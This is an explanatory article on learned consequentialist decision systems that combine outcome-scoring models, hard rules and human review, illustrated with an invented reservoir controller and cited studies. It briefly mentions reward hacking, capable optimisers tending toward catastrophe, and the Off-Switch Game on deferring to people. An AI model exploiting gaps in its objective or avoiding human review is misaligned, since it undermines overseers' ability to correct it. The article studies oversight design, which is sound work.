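# Learned consequentialist decision systems with fixed rules and human review of high-damage and close decisions

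## What the system is and how it decides

A learned consequentialist decision system is software that chooses between courses of action using a *learned consequentialist model*, a trained model that predicts the outcomes of each option, scores them, and ranks the options by expected score, whatever kind of act each one is. In the full design, fixed rules remove some options before the model ranks the rest, and a person takes over when the predicted harm is large or the best two options score almost the same.

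No single work seems to define this whole design. Its parts come from machine ethics (the field concerned with building moral limits and moral reasoning into machines), decision theory, research on when a model should defer to a person, and practice in medicine, driving, finance and war. The machine-ethics part has a fairly clear history, which *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes. Arkin introduced the "ethical governor", which suppresses or alters an autonomous weapon's lethal output until that output complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Winfield and colleagues proposed a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcomes of candidate actions and filters the actions accordingly. Some recent architectures keep reasoning about obligations separate from optimisation.

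Human review also has other sources, most clearly banking. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for software agents in organisations, outlines the rules a bank would want: small, reversible actions run automatically, staff check medium-sized ones afterwards, anything above a threshold needs human approval first, and the system cannot take some actions at all. It leaves the thresholds to future work.

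### What makes the model consequentialist

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences. The nature of the act and the history behind it don't matter in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a broken promise. Classical utilitarians think the right act is the one with the greatest balance of good over bad, so they object to breaking a promise because of the people it will hurt, not because someone made a promise.

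Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the maximising version as a formula:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid a)}\,[\,v(c)\,]$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to consequence $c$, and $v(c)$ is the value of that consequence. For each action, the system multiplies the value of every possible consequence by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the action with the largest sum. Deontological theories, which forbid or require certain acts regardless of their consequences, fit into the same formula as constraints on $A$. In this design, the model supplies $p$ and $v$, and the rules restrict $A$.

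Whether a learned model is strictly consequentialist depends on what goes into $v$. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a reward function consequentialist when it depends only on the outcome, not on how the outcome came about. The paper contrasts this with objectives that grade the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. One way to check a model is to compare its scores for two options that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A strictly consequentialist model gives both the same score, even if one involves a lie.

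A designer could get around the check by listing an act, such as "a lie told", among the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think any plausible moral theory can be presented as a version of consequentialism in this way. For the model to be consequentialist in more than name, its outcomes must be things like flooded cellars and empty reservoirs, and must not include the kind of act that led to them.

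The label also belongs to the model and not to the system around it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, sorts published systems by moral theory and counts one as consequentialist if its designers coded no explicit rules or norms. A system that optimises a utility function on top of coded norms goes into the deontological pile. By that sorting the complete design would be deontological, although the model inside it scores nothing except outcomes. (Most of the reviewed papers did not state their ethics, so the sorting is the reviewers' own reading.)

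Scoring by outcomes is probably popular largely because it suits the tools of machine learning. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) survey 172 papers and attribute the approach's success to utility functions and reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by reward. They list weaknesses including the difficulty of assigning utilities to outcomes at all, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a gap between the objective and what its designers wanted. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed consequentialist objective tends to produce catastrophe, whereas a random or simple agent would be harmless. Their proof concerns agents with a vast space of strategies to search, so it bears only weakly on a controller with two settings.

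McKinlay and colleagues also report growing support for combining moral theories, and a warning from one author, Stenseke, against picking convenient features from several theories without asking how they work together. A design that combines a maximiser, some prohibitions and a reviewer is open to that criticism.

### One decision, in order

Take an invented example. A controller runs the gates of a network of reservoirs, and before a storm it has to choose between holding water and releasing it early. Holding risks an overflow if the rain is heavy. Releasing floods some low land and wastes water that farms will want in summer. The controller measures damage in thousands of euros. Its operators have set the damage threshold at 1,000 (a million euros) and the gap margin at 10, and each review by a person costs 5. It handles a decision like this:

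```
options = every available option
allowed = the options that no hard rule forbids
if allowed is empty: escalate

for each option in allowed:
    predict its outcomes and their probabilities
    damage[option] = expected harm
    score[option]  = expected value

best, second = the two highest-scoring options in allowed

if damage[best] > damage threshold:           escalate
if score[best] - score[second] < gap margin:  escalate
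    (skip this test if only one option is left)
otherwise:                                    carry out best

escalate = start the fallback action,
           pass the case to a person,
           carry out what the person decides
```

A *hard rule* removes an option from consideration however good its predicted outcome. A large penalty in the option's score is weaker, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Sarker (2026) makes this distinction explicit in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, which treats any option that breaks a binding constraint as infeasible and ranks only the rest. Sarker, an independent researcher, ran the framework only on synthetic decisions, so the paper describes a coherent design but doesn't show that it performs well in use.

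The system next predicts the outcome of each available action and scores it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a simple example from experiments by Winfield's group. A small robot moved towards a goal while other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. Before acting, the robot simulated each available action, scored it on progress to the goal and danger to itself and the "humans", and chose the action with the highest score. When one "human" was at risk, the robot rescued it every time. When two were at risk, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, depending on noise, starting positions and whether it had time to reach both. Even the highest-scoring action can therefore have a bad outcome.

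*Predicted damage* is the model's estimate of the harm an option will cause, in one stated unit such as money, injuries or life-years. In the reservoir example, the score is the predicted damage with a minus sign. Most real scores combine harm with benefit, so damage has to be recorded separately. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proves that expected-utility maximisers are indifferent to harm, meaning they will accept more of it for an equal increase in benefit. For example, an option that gains 5,000 and destroys 4,000 ties with one that gains 1,000 and destroys nothing. The *damage trigger* escalates a decision when predicted damage exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold below 4,000, it would escalate the first option but not the second, even though their scores are equal.

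The *utility gap* is the difference between the predicted scores of the best and second-best options. The *gap trigger* sends the decision to human review when that gap is smaller than a set margin. Without such a trigger, a maximiser settles close calls by itself and breaks exact ties arbitrarily. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the agent takes one of the tied options. Marklund and colleagues number the possible outcome distributions in advance and break ties by taking the lowest number. This rule is convenient in a proof but an odd way to make a real decision, such as whether to flood a valley.

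*Escalation* means passing a decision to a person before anything is done. The *fallback action* is what the system does while it waits for a person, or if nobody answers. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a payment desk that holds a payment if the screening model fails to answer, because holding a payment delays it by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The paper advises against using this pattern when the stricter outcome is itself harmful. The reservoir looks like such a case, because if the fallback is to leave the gates as they are, waiting for a person amounts to holding the water.

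The closest published relative of the whole procedure is probably Climate RADAR, a warning system for flash floods and heatwaves presented in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026). Its planned autonomous engine would act alone only if three tests pass in turn: uncertainty is low enough, harm potential (the number of people exposed times the severity of the hazard) is low enough, and the action stays within limits on its reach and can still be rolled back. Anything else goes to an operator with a package of evidence. Climate RADAR measures how uncertain the model is, whereas the reservoir controller measures the gap between options, and the two measures can differ greatly. The developers tested only the decision support that comes before the autonomous engine.

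All of these tests use numbers that the model produces, so they depend heavily on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred storms an 80% chance of causing an overflow, about eighty of them will cause one. In the Climate RADAR results, calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but the accompanying curve compares predicted risk with how often people carried out the recommended action, not with how often the predicted harm occurred. Handschuh and colleagues advise against ever using a model's own confidence to decide which cases go to a person. They prefer to pass on the cases that the rules leave undecided, or to use measured precision, though only one demonstration run supports this advice.

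The order of the steps matters most for the rules. Suppose that holding the water and releasing it would each cause damage of 600, while a side channel through an inhabited street would cause 400 but is forbidden by a hard rule. If the rule runs first, the model compares 600 with 600 and the gap trigger fires. If the rule runs last, the model chooses the channel by a gap of 200, with damage well under the threshold, so neither trigger fires. The rule then removes the channel, and nobody notices that the two remaining options are tied. A late rule can also cause an unnecessary review. If holding would cause damage of 600, releasing 500 and the forbidden channel 495, the gap trigger would call in a person to choose between releasing the water and an option that was never available.

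The two triggers, by contrast, can run in either order and still escalate the same cases. The order changes only which reason the reviewer receives first. Both have to run before the action, because released water can't be recovered. The damage trigger tests only the option the model is about to take. A trigger that fired on high damage from any option would escalate decisions with an obvious answer, such as one where holding would cause damage of 3,000 and releasing would cause 100.

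### Four storms

The table shows four decisions for the invented controller. The error column gives the standard deviation of the model's error in predicting the difference between the two options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true difference lies within one standard deviation of the predicted difference about two times in three.

| Case | Hold | Release | Error | Utility gap | Damage of best option | Trigger that fires |
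|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 40 | gap |
| 2 | 600 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 600 | gap |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | damage |
| 4 | 600 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 500 | none |

In cases 1 and 2, the gap is zero, below the margin of 10, and the best option's damage is under 1,000, so only the gap triggers human review. In case 3, releasing is ahead by 1,000, but a person has to approve it because it would cause 2,000 in damage, twice the threshold. Case 4 passes both tests, so the controller opens the gates on its own.

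Neither trigger uses the error column. The gap trigger treats cases 1 and 2 alike, although the model can be wrong about the difference by a few thousand euros in one and by a few hundred thousand in the other. Case 3 goes to a human reviewer even though its lead is five times the model's error, while case 4 goes ahead without review on a lead half that size. It may or may not be right to review case 3 and not case 4.

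Designers disagree about how to handle cases like these. Some rely on rules and let the model optimise freely within them, as in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which builds norms into the step by which a learning agent improves its behaviour. Others want a person to review every high-damage decision, or every close one, where the options may be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A third group rejects both approaches and wants review only when its value, the expected improvement in the decision, outweighs the burden of reviewing. Those most sceptical of review would leave the choice to the model once it is good enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a level of capability beyond which the model alone beats both an unaided person and an assisted one, though only if people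 neglect how far the model's information overlaps with their own. The case for review therefore depends heavily on how well people do it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, and deferring to a person is more useful when the car is less certain and the person's judgement is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies a further problem with sending close decisions to a person, since a machine with no uncertainty never gains by deferring when two options are closer together than its supervisor can tell apart. The other questions are whether the model's estimates are good enough to decide when to call someone, how many cases people can handle in the time available, and whether someone should have to answer for the decision even where review does not improve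 it.

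## Rules that limit what the model may choose

A hard rule changes a decision only when the model would otherwise choose an option the rule forbids. In the reservoir example, the rule against sending water down an inhabited street has no effect until a storm in which the model predicts that using the street would do the least damage. Defenders of hard rules have to justify the rule in that case.

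### The case for hard rules

The oldest argument for fixed rules is that some acts are wrong whatever their results. On this view, people have a claim against anyone who would flood their street on purpose, however many farms downstream would get a better harvest. An outcome score can't represent that claim, because a large enough gain can outweigh even a very large penalty.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a model trained on human behaviour learns what people do, and that facts alone can't validly establish what anyone ought to do. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and started repeating their racist and misogynistic messages, so Microsoft shut it down. They argue that training on unbiased people would not solve the problem, because research finds unconscious bias in most groups, including professional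 ethicists. Someone would also have to decide which data count as unbiased, which takes a principle that the data can't supply.

Kim and colleagues use machine learning only to supply facts. An action plan has the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Designers derive a test proposition from an ethical principle. This is a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and a learned model can estimate whether it is true. Suppose a reservoir operator plans to under-report releases whenever farmers would otherwise complain. Under a principle of generalisation, the plan passes only if it would still work when every operator with the same reasons adopted it. It presumably wouldn't, because farmers would stop believing the reports. The learned model predicts whether farmers would stop believing them, but does not decide whether lying is wrong. Kim and colleagues do not defend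 their principles at length, and a critic can ask why a designer should adopt those and not others. But the same question arises for an outcome score, because somebody has to choose what it counts.

Rules are also easier to check. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, note that training can make an action very unlikely while leaving some chance of it, whereas a formal rule excludes it within the modelled system, and engineers can sometimes prove this. A resident can read the rule about the street and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

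Finally, a rule can hold when predictions fail. "Never open the side channel" works however wrong the rainfall forecast is. Adding a condition reduces that advantage. "Never open the side channel while people are in the street" fails if the system doesn't detect the people.

### Removing options before scoring

The simplest construction is the filter that the reservoir controller uses, which drops forbidden options before the model scores the rest. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives a strict version of the test, called the Right-to-Act protocol:

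$$D(a) = \text{allow} \iff C_1(a) = C_2(a) = \dots = C_n(a) = 1$$

Here $C_i(a)$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds for action $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions might cover reversibility, proportionality or sufficient evidence, but Lavi leaves the list to each field. If any condition fails, the system defers, escalates or asks for more information.

Lavi gives the example of an online platform whose model recommends disabling an account immediately. Automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, high model confidence and past suspicious activity raise a weighted score above the threshold. But nobody has checked the context, and a compromised device could have produced the same signals. A system that relied only on the score would disable the account, while the protocol passes the case to a person or asks for more information. Lavi invented the example and did no testing on data.

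Lavi also offers a proof that weighted scores can't guarantee this kind of protection. It constructs an action that fails one required condition but does well enough on everything else to clear the threshold. The proof therefore applies only to scores in which the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves, as they can in an ordinary risk score. It doesn't apply if, for example, five yes-or-no conditions each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 5, because a single failure then blocks the action. Lavi would presumably call this a hard constraint written as a sum, and the corollary to the proof leaves room for that.

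Lavi puts the check between the model's decision and its execution, so a refusal stops the process instead of moving the system to its next-best option. The reservoir controller applies its rules earlier and still has a ranking of the remaining options.

A designer has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. The catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues includes a pattern in which rules admit, refuse or narrow a model's proposal, and they insist on keeping "unknown" separate from "false". Lavi's conditions must hold before an action is allowed, so a missing fact blocks the action. With a prohibition, a missing fact can leave the action available. For example, if a rule removes options that flood an inhabited street, and nobody knows whether the street is inhabited, an option that floods it stays available unless the designer has written that unknown counts as inhabited.

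A model that learned without a filter can also perform badly once one is added. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed a "moral shield" that restricts a reinforcement-learning agent to actions that fit the moral reasons it recognises. Dargasz built and tested one in a simulated grid world for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). The agent carries a package across a river by a narrow bridge, where it can push people into the water. A guard network estimates the risk that each move will push someone, and the shield removes moves whose estimated risk exceeds 0.8.

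One test had two bridges, and a person who never moved blocked the one on the shorter route. When Dargasz switched the shield on for an agent that had trained without it, the agent kept trying the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. An agent that had trained with the shield took the other bridge, delivered all 1,000 packages and pushed nobody. The reservoir controller is less exposed to this failure because it chooses once per storm, but its forecast for holding water will still be wrong if it is based on opening the side channel later and a rule forbids that.

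Dargasz then moved the stationary person to the other bridge without retraining anything. The agent delivered every package but pushed the person off 438 times, because the guard network had not been trained with anyone standing there and rated the crossing as safe. Retraining only the guard network ended the pushing but cut deliveries to 586 of the 1,000 packages. The agent delivered all 1,000 without pushing anyone only after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network. The rule against pushing was in force throughout, but the learned detector failed to recognise when it applied. A rule that must hold even when the model is wrong should probably depend on a condition that something other than the model can check.

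### Ordering principles

A filter treats every rule as absolute, so it has no answer when two of them conflict. Drechsler and Plump avoid this by ranking most principles and making only a few absolute. Their illustrative order runs from protecting life (priority 100) through avoiding serious harm (90), autonomy (70), not manipulating people (60), truthfulness (50) and privacy (40) to keeping commitments (30). Non-discrimination stands outside the trade-offs as a hard rule. The numbers give only an order, so life does not count twice as much as truthfulness. The program compares two options like this:

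1. If one option breaks a hard rule and the other doesn't, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, count the violations of each option at the highest priority. The option with fewer wins.
3. If the counts are equal, repeat the count one level down.
4. If they are equal at every level, report that the principles don't settle the case.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life and lying breaks truthfulness, so the comparison ends at priority 100 and the program chooses to lie. The designer doesn't need to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records the lie as a violation. When the comparison ends in a tie, the designer can ask a person, add a principle or fall back on another objective. In this design the obvious choice of objective is the outcome score, which would be used to choose among the tied options.

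Drechsler and Plump supply a short program and worked examples, but no experiment. Their marks are also very coarse. An option either endangers human life or doesn't, so one that endangers a single person ties at the top level with one that endangers a thousand, and the choice between them could depend on privacy. Drechsler and Plump concede that a fixed order may be too rigid and that a usable version may need thresholds and a way to handle uncertainty.

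Dargasz's agent learned an order of this kind. It starts with no moral reasons and receives corrections from a "moral judge", which was a small rule-based program in the experiments, though Dargasz intends people to fill the role. The corrections taught the agent that someone on the bridge is a reason not to push, that someone in the water is a reason to rescue, and that rescue takes priority. Dargasz defends this order on the grounds that the judge had no information about how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in.

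Someone was in the water in 631 of 1,000 runs, and the agent rescued them every time. In 44 of those runs the two reasons conflicted, and the agent always pushed the person on the bridge. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing. It never pushed anyone, and it rescued people in all 874 runs in which someone was in the water. It had learned to wait one step for the bridge to clear, which still left enough time for the rescue.

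The ordered agent can't learn that, because its order ignores probabilities. Dargasz next started every run in the conflict and made the outcomes random, so that a collision pushed someone in half the time. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent reached them in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed the other person 456 times. At 30%, it rescued 413 people and pushed 450. The benefit nearly halved while the harm stayed about the same, but the agent's priorities did not change. Dargasz also sees an advantage in fixed priorities, since an agent trained on reward might change its behaviour abruptly when the drowning risk goes from 10% to 11%, a difference nobody would think morally important.

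The reward-trained agent also lost its lead when the world changed. In the test with the person moved to the other bridge, it delivered only 477 packages and pushed people 195 times. Both agents did badly when the spot where people fall in was moved: the ordered one made 99 rescues in 396 runs with someone in the water, and the reward-trained one made 61 in 791. Repairing the ordered agent then took one new network, but the reward-trained agent needed a new reward weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating that weight took longer than Dargasz's two-hour limit. These results come from toy worlds, but they suggest that reward training can find better compromises in the world the agent was trained in, while separate rules are easier to repair.

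### Checking rules while the system runs

SLEEC rules (the letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) contain their exceptions. Each has the form "if this, then do that, unless something else, in which case do another thing". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of them for a care robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. One reads roughly as follows:

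- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask on the screen how they want to continue.
- Unless the exercises caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

While the robot works, a monitoring program turns its sensor readings into true-or-false conditions. A rule engine finds the clause that applies and returns a duty, and another program translates that duty into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. Unlike a filter, which only removes options, these rules can also require an action. The operators can change the rules without changing the rest of the robot.

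In De Sanctis and colleagues' published logic, an exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones apply too. They chose the order of the exceptions so that the robot wouldn't call a nurse whenever a patient lacked motivation. Taken literally, though, the logic would also make the robot show the next exercise to a patient who finished every repetition but pulled a muscle doing so. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program.

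The team ran 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system returned the expected duty in all of them, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the test shows only that the software follows them. To assess whether the rules were good, the team interviewed four academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, and then made several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. In a further test with artificial rule sets, the rule engine's delay grew with roughly the square of the number of clauses, which shouldn't matter for sets of this size. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a humanoid robot, although that prototype ignores the time limits in the rules.

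Written exceptions are easy to read, but someone has to think of each one beforehand. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules miss a situation, the system may behave unacceptably with no way to recover. When principles are ranked instead, comparing them produces the exceptions, but it also produces results that nobody has checked.

### Ethics in the training signal

Designers can also put ethics into the reward instead of using rules, as in Dargasz's second agent. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to vehicles. It describes a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. By default, 30% of the reward comes from fixed safety terms and 70% from a model of human preferences, which the team trained on comparisons of pairs of outcomes by two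 college-recruited raters.

The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, trained on 160 and tested on 40. An answer counted as correct if it minimised pedestrian casualties. The agent trained with human preferences got 42.5% right. It never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of all the scenarios, so always swerving left would have done better. Without the human preferences, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The gap is large, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable, because 42.5% is exactly 17 of the 40 test scenarios, while 90.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them and seems to come from a training curve.

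Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent learned this preference accurately. They may be right, but they also report that the preference model overfitted to noise in the ratings, and two raters can't show what people in general prefer. The experiment still illustrates the worry that Kim and colleagues raise, because Mbrice's team specified one ethical theory and the human feedback taught the agent something else.

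The "Kantian" version of the system doesn't test hard rules either. The correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to keep course, so an agent could score perfectly while ignoring the details of each scenario, and the team treats this version only as a check that the training worked. The design includes an optional penalty of 100 for swerving into pedestrians. The team considers the penalty large enough that the agent would never choose to do so, but it is not a hard rule.

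### The consequentialist objection

Let $F$ be the set of options that the rules allow and $A$ the set of all options. Then

$$\max_{a \in F} \mathbb{E}[v(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[v(a)]$$

because the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger set that contains it. The two sides are equal when the model's favourite is in $F$ or something in $F$ ties with it. In every other case the rule makes the expected outcome worse by the model's own account. In the storm where holding and releasing would each cause damage of 600 and the street channel only 400, the rule costs 200,000 euros. A consequentialist will ask what the money bought.

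Someone who thinks the rule should never be broken can answer that following it respected the residents' claim, and that the model's account leaves out such claims. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks only outcomes matter.

The philosopher R. M. Hare, himself a utilitarian, gives them a different reply. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguishes two levels. At the critical level, a person with full information and plenty of time works out which act or general principle has the best consequences. At the intuitive level, people follow principles they have already adopted, because in the moment they lack information and time and easily persuade themselves that their own case is special. Only an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge could do without the intuitive level. In the controller's case, the designers do the critical thinking in advance, and the hard rules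 are the result. The designers accept a worse predicted outcome in some storms to get a better actual outcome across all of them.

Suppose the model prefers the street channel in ten storms. In nine of them, the channel causes 200 less damage than the alternative, as predicted. In the tenth, a wall gives way and the channel causes 5,000 more. A rule against the channel would therefore reduce total damage over the ten storms by 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200.

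The weak point in Hare's reply is that a well-calibrated model would already have allowed for the tenth storm and would not have ranked the channel first. The reply works only if the model is wrong in this type of case and the designers know it. If they know, a critic can tell them to correct the model instead of forbidding the channel. The best answer is probably that people can know a model is overconfident about flooded streets without knowing in which storms, and a ban is then a crude but usable correction. Part of Hare's case also doesn't apply to machines, since a controller has time to calculate. But a controller still lacks information, and it might also tend to favour the options whose benefits it overestimates.

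Threshold deontology holds that a rule binds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but yields once the stakes are high enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is one of its best-known defenders. For the reservoir, the ban on opening the side channel might lapse when doing so would avert at least 50 million euros of damage. This would stop the controller from letting a city flood to keep one street dry, as an absolute rule would require. Larry Alexander, also a legal philosopher, objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary, and it is hard to explain why the residents' claim should hold when the damage averted is just under 50 million euros and disappear when it is just over.

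The threshold has a further problem in a machine, because the model estimates the stakes. If a model mistakenly doubled its flood forecasts, the system could flood the street when the actual stakes were only half the intended level, which is the kind of case the rule exists for. A designer who still wants a threshold could have the system send a person a request to lift the rule when the threshold is reached, much as it does when an ordinary option reaches the damage threshold, and never let it release the water without approval.

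### When every option breaks a rule

If rules only forbid things, a system can usually obey them all by doing nothing. That stops being true once some rules require action, or once doing nothing is harmful. Suppose the reservoir has a second hard rule, that the dam must never overflow. In an extreme storm, holding the water and releasing it early might both lead to an overflow, while using the side channel would flood the street, so the filter would reject every option.

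Under the Right-to-Act protocol the outcome is non-action. At the reservoir, the system would hold the water and let the dam overflow without comparing that with flooding the street. De Sanctis and colleagues try to remove conflicts before the robot runs, for example by checking that no two rules can require it to open and close a door at the same time. This is feasible for nine rules and foreseeable situations. Drechsler and Plump's framework reports that no admissible option exists, but their printed code also compares the options by priority when both break a hard rule, so a designer could act on that ranking.

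The reservoir controller escalates when the rules leave it no option. The water keeps rising while someone reads the message, and the fallback action may break a rule too. The operators therefore have to decide in advance which hard rule to break first, and an ordered list like Drechsler and Plump's is a reasonable way to record that order.

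## Sending high-damage decisions to a person

Hard rules can allow an option that is very harmful, so the damage trigger sends such decisions to a person. In case 3 of the four storms, for example, releasing the water is allowed and clearly better than holding it, but would cause damage of 2,000.

### Why size might be enough

The best argument for sending high-damage decisions to a person is that a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a campsite opened in the valley last month and the model's maps don't show it. The model will predict damage of 2,000 with its usual error of 200, because it learned that error from past storms, when there was no campsite. A local operator may know about the campsite. A trigger based on the size of the predicted damage sends the decision to that operator, while one based only on the model's uncertainty would not.

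Errors also do more damage when the stakes are large. A 10% error is 4 on a decision of 40 and 200 on a decision of 2,000, while a review costs 5 in both cases.

Some harm is also irreversible. Operators can compensate a farmer for a flooded field and correct the model after a run of small mistakes, but they can't bring back someone who drowned, and disasters are too rare for the model to learn much from them. Monetary value is a poor measure of irreversibility, since a poisoned well worth 900 may never be usable again, while a lost harvest worth 2,000 can be regrown. A designer who cares about irreversibility should probably test for it separately, as Climate RADAR's planned engine does by checking whether an action can be rolled back.

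The damage estimate comes from the same model, which weakens this argument. If the model predicts 900 instead of 2,000 because of the missing campsite, the trigger won't send the decision to a person. The model also tends to underestimate the damage from the option it ranks best. So the trigger helps most when the model is roughly right about the scale of the harm but wrong about something else.

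### Three ways to measure damage

The controller compares the mean damage with its threshold. It could instead use the probability that damage exceeds a limit, or the average damage in the worst cases (for example, the worst 5%), which finance calls expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. The table gives all three quantities for four invented options.

| Option | Mean | Chance of more than 1,000 | Average of the worst 5% |
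|---|---|---|---|
| 900 for certain | 900 | 0% | 900 |
| 10% chance of 1,500, otherwise nothing | 150 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 1% chance of 50,000, otherwise nothing | 500 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1% chance of 500,000, otherwise nothing | 5,000 | 1% | 100,000 |

The third option shows why the choice of measure matters. Its mean damage is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500, below the threshold of 1,000, so the controller carries it out alone. The worst 5% of cases are the 1% in which the disaster happens and another 4% in which nothing happens. Their average damage is (1 × 50,000 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 10,000, ten times the threshold.

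The mean is a sensible measure for an operator who makes thousands of similar decisions and can cover the losses from bad ones with the gains from good ones, but a poor measure when a single bad outcome would ruin the operator or kill people.

The probability of exceeding a limit is a suitable measure when harm starts at a natural threshold, such as when water tops a levee. It requires a limit and an acceptable probability, and it doesn't reflect how far a loss exceeds the limit. In the table, it is 1% whether the possible loss is 50,000 or 500,000.

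The worst-case average does take the size of the disaster into account. For a tail containing a share $q$ of the cases, the usual formula, from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), is

$$\text{CVaR}_q(D) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D - t, 0)] \right\}$$

where $D$ is the damage and $t$ is a cut-off that the formula adjusts until the total is as small as possible. For the third option the best $t$ is 0, which gives 0 + 20 × 500 = 10,000 again.

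The designer also has to choose $q$, which matters as much as the threshold. For the same option, the worst 1% averages 50,000, the worst 20% averages 2,500 and the worst half averages exactly 1,000. A smaller tail is also harder to estimate. If the model simulates 100 storms, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the disaster, in which case all three measures are zero. With 1,000 simulated storms, about ten contain it, give or take three, so the estimate for the worst 5% will usually fall between 7,000 and 13,000, which is accurate enough to compare with 1,000.

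A tail measure sends more cases to people than the mean does at the same threshold. At a threshold of 1,000, the worst-5% test would escalate the second option in the table, whose mean is only 150. A designer could keep the mean test and add a tail test with a higher threshold, for instance escalating when the mean passes 1,000 or the worst 5% average more than 5,000. The model can still rank the options by expected score, whichever measure triggers escalation.

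### Expected Moral Shortfall

Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026), in *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, apply the worst-case average to ethics. They give each decision an "ethical judgement", a weighted sum that covers the severity, usefulness and duration of its consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upholds or violates. Low scores are bad. The shortfall is meant to capture how bad the lowest-scoring decisions are, and it becomes an extra term in the loss that a neural network minimises during training:

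$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \cdot \text{EMS}, \qquad \text{EMS} = \min_{c}\left\{ c + \frac{S(c)}{1-\theta} \right\}$$

Here $c$ is a cut-off, $S(c)$ is the average amount by which the decisions' ethical judgements fall short of it (counting zero for those above it), and $\lambda$ is the weight on the ethical term. The printed formula seems to contain a sign error. Both parts of the expression being minimised grow with $c$, so the minimisation would pick the lowest cut-off available. Putting a minus sign before the first $c$ fixes this. Aijaz and colleagues also treat $\theta$ as the share of cases in the tail, although in the formula that share is $1-\theta$.

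They tested the method on 770 graduate applications and 32,582 loan applications, and mapped the features to ethical quantities by hand. For a loan, severity is the amount divided by the applicant's income. An applicant who has defaulted gets 0.5 for principles upheld if their income is high and 0 if it is low, which is itself a contestable moral judgement. The table shows a deep network's accuracy under each treatment. "Override" means a fixed moral cut-off replaces the network's decision.

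| Treatment | Admissions | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical term | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| Shortfall, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Shortfall, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| Shortfall, θ = 1.0 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Override | 57.86% | 69.46% |

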